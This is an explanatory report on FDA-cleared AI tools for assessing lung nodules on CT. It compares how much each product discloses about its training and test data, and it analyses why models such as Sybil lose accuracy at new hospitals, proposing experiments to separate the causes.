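Companies need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such software in the United States, and the FDA publishes a summary of each application. These summaries describe the tests in some detail but contain little information about the training data. Recent examples include the summaries for RevealAI-Lung (FDA, 2026), cleared in January, and eyonis LCS (FDA, 2026), cleared in February. The table adds Synapse Lung Nodule AI, an FDA-cleared detector from Fujifilm, and Optellum, whose training data the RevealAI-Lung summary describes for comparison.

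| Product | Training data disclosed | Test of the software alone | Radiologists' mean AUC without and with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevealAI-Lung | NLST nodules of 4–30 mm, number not given | 675 patients, 276 with cancer: AUC above 0.8 in each of three groups | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Optellum | 8% malignant and 95% from screening, total not given | "Performed as expected" | 0.82 and 0.89 (includes lung physicians) |
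| eyonis LCS | "Large databases" | 1,147 patients, 342 with cancer: AUC 0.904 | 0.828 and 0.843 |
| Synapse Lung Nodule AI | "Chest CT images" | 300 scans, 100 with nodules: 78% sensitivity at 0.76 false alarms per scan | 0.768 and 0.835 (detection only) |

None of the four entries gives the number of cancers used to train the software. Innolitics, which summarises FDA documents, notes that the document for InferRead, Infervision's product, gives no training sample size either. Across medicine, 368 of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had summaries without this number. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether more cases still help by plotting the accuracy of marketed products against the size of their training sets.

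The test sets are larger than those in most academic papers. The eyonis test had 342 cancers from seven sources in Europe and the United States, more than twice as many as LUNA25's, and the interval for its AUC is narrow, from 0.881 to 0.926. Its maker, Median Technologies, raised the share of cancers, adjusted the mix of nodules by size and by whether their edges were spiky, and left out cancers that appear only as haze, so the patients were not a random sample. It also accepted 12 months without growth as proof that a nodule was benign. RevealAI-Lung's tests required a biopsy or two years of follow-up, which catches more of the slow-growing cancers.

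The last column doesn't reliably show which product helps radiologists most. RevealAI-Lung's reader study used 108 cases matched for size, on which ten unaided radiologists scored barely better than chance. That left much more room for improvement than in the eyonis study, where 16 radiologists started at 0.828. An earlier academic study of RevealAI-Lung's score, *Clinical Impact and Generalizability of a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Tool* (2023), reports an AUC of 0.89 on 704 NLST nodules, compared with 0.86–0.88 for existing risk formulas. That result alone would suggest that the score adds very little.

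A product may also be used on patients unlike those it was trained on. RevealAI-Lung was trained on screening patients, but the FDA cleared it only for nodules found by chance on scans taken for other reasons. Its maker tested it on such patients in the United States, Canada and Britain, but 41% of them had cancer, so they were hardly typical of people with a small nodule found this way.

European approval leaves similar gaps. A congress abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* reviews 16 products approved for sale in Europe. Nine estimate the risk of cancer, five with the PanCan formula and four with their own methods. None evaluates airway or cystic nodules, the rare types with the fewest training examples. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that only four studies of such products were prospective, meaning that they enrolled patients and then followed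 them.

All the tests with detailed results above used old scans, so they could include only patients whose records were complete enough. Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* says the LUNA25 researchers want prospective studies before such systems enter routine care. Antonissen told RSNA the same about her team's model.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

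A system can do worse at a new hospital because it learned from too few cases, or because the new hospital's patients, scanners or definition of cancer are different. Li et al.'s groups differed in several of these ways. In the NLST test group, 17% of patients had cancer, 5% had had cancer before, and all had smoked. In the biopsied group, 62% had cancer, 52% had had cancer before, and 76% had smoked. The biopsied group's scans also had slices less than half as thick, and the team counted cancers over one year instead of two. Readers cannot tell from the two AUCs alone how much each cause contributed to the drop, although some results narrow the possibilities.

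Too few training cases should lower accuracy on all new patients, including those from the same source as the training data. Sybil scored 0.881 on NLST patients it had never seen, so overfitting to individual patients cannot explain why it did so much worse elsewhere. The learning curve that RSNA described was also nearly flat by the end, even though the test patients were Danish. More scans of the same kind would probably not have prevented Sybil's drop in accuracy. Sybil may still have needed other kinds of cases, since NLST enrolled only people who had smoked.

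The Brock formula helps show whether the biopsied patients were harder to diagnose. It uses a radiologist's description of the nodule and never processes the image, so a change of scanner should barely affect it. Brock's AUC was 0.29 lower for the biopsied patients than for the NLST patients with nodules, and Sybil's was 0.26 lower. The simplest explanation is that the biopsied nodules were hard for any method to classify. Doctors choose nodules for biopsy partly by size, shape and smoking history, so these facts no longer separate the cancers from the rest.

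That explanation is incomplete. Matching the DECAMP nodules for size should have lowered Brock's AUC sharply, but it fell by only 0.13, while Sybil's fell by 0.27. A network that compared scans over time scored 0.823 on the same group. Growth remains informative when size is not, but Sybil cannot measure growth because it uses only one scan.

Sybil had its two best results in the groups with the thickest slices, NLST and Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh patients were probably easier to diagnose, since Mayo and Brock also had their best results there. The link with slice thickness may therefore be a coincidence, although thinner slices could explain part of the pattern if they differed from Sybil's training scans.

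The definition of cancer can change an AUC even when the scans and the program stay the same. Antonissen's model had an AUC of 0.98 for cancers diagnosed within a year, 0.96 within two years and 0.94 over the whole screening period. A cancer found three years later may have been tiny or invisible on the first scan. The AUC can also vary with the type of cancer. On NLST patients with nodules, Sybil had an AUC of 0.899 for the common non-small cell cancers but 0.728 for small cell cancers, of which there were only 18. Li et al. took the outcomes of one Vanderbilt group from hospital diagnosis codes that included metastases, which Sybil was not trained to predict.

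Researchers could isolate each cause by changing one thing at a time:

- **Number of cases:** train the same network on 100, 200 and 400 cancers from one source, and test every version at both the old and the new hospital.
- **Patients:** select NLST patients who match the new hospital's in nodule size, nodule type and smoking history. If the AUC falls as far on them as it did at the new hospital, the mix of patients is enough to explain the drop.
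- **Scanner settings:** build two sets of images from the same raw scanner data, one with thick slices and one with thin. The patients and diagnoses are then identical, and nobody needs a second scan.
- **Outcome definition:** score the same scans twice, once counting metastases as cancer and once leaving them out, or with one year of follow-up and then with three.

Another useful experiment is to swap the training sources. Suppose a network trained on 200 NLST cancers scores 0.88 on new NLST patients and 0.78 at another hospital. A second network, identical in design, is trained on 200 cancers from that hospital. If it also scores 0.78 on new patients there, the hospital's cases are harder. If it scores 0.88, the first network's training data did not match the hospital's patients, and fine-tuning on local cases should help. Li et al. recommend such fine-tuning but did not run this comparison.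 DeepLungIPN, which was trained on patients with nodules found by chance, beat Sybil by 0.16 on the patients from Vanderbilt and the veterans' hospital. However, it also used clinical facts and a blood test, so its training patients may not be the reason.

Vanderbilt's screening programme is too small for the swap. It would need about 80 cancers, or roughly 3,000 patients at its cancer rate, just to have an 80% chance of confirming a true drop of 0.10 from Sybil's NLST result. A team could make a first attempt with public data by training one network on 200 malignant nodules from the Duke collection and another on 200 from LUNA25, then using cross-validation to test both networks on both collections.
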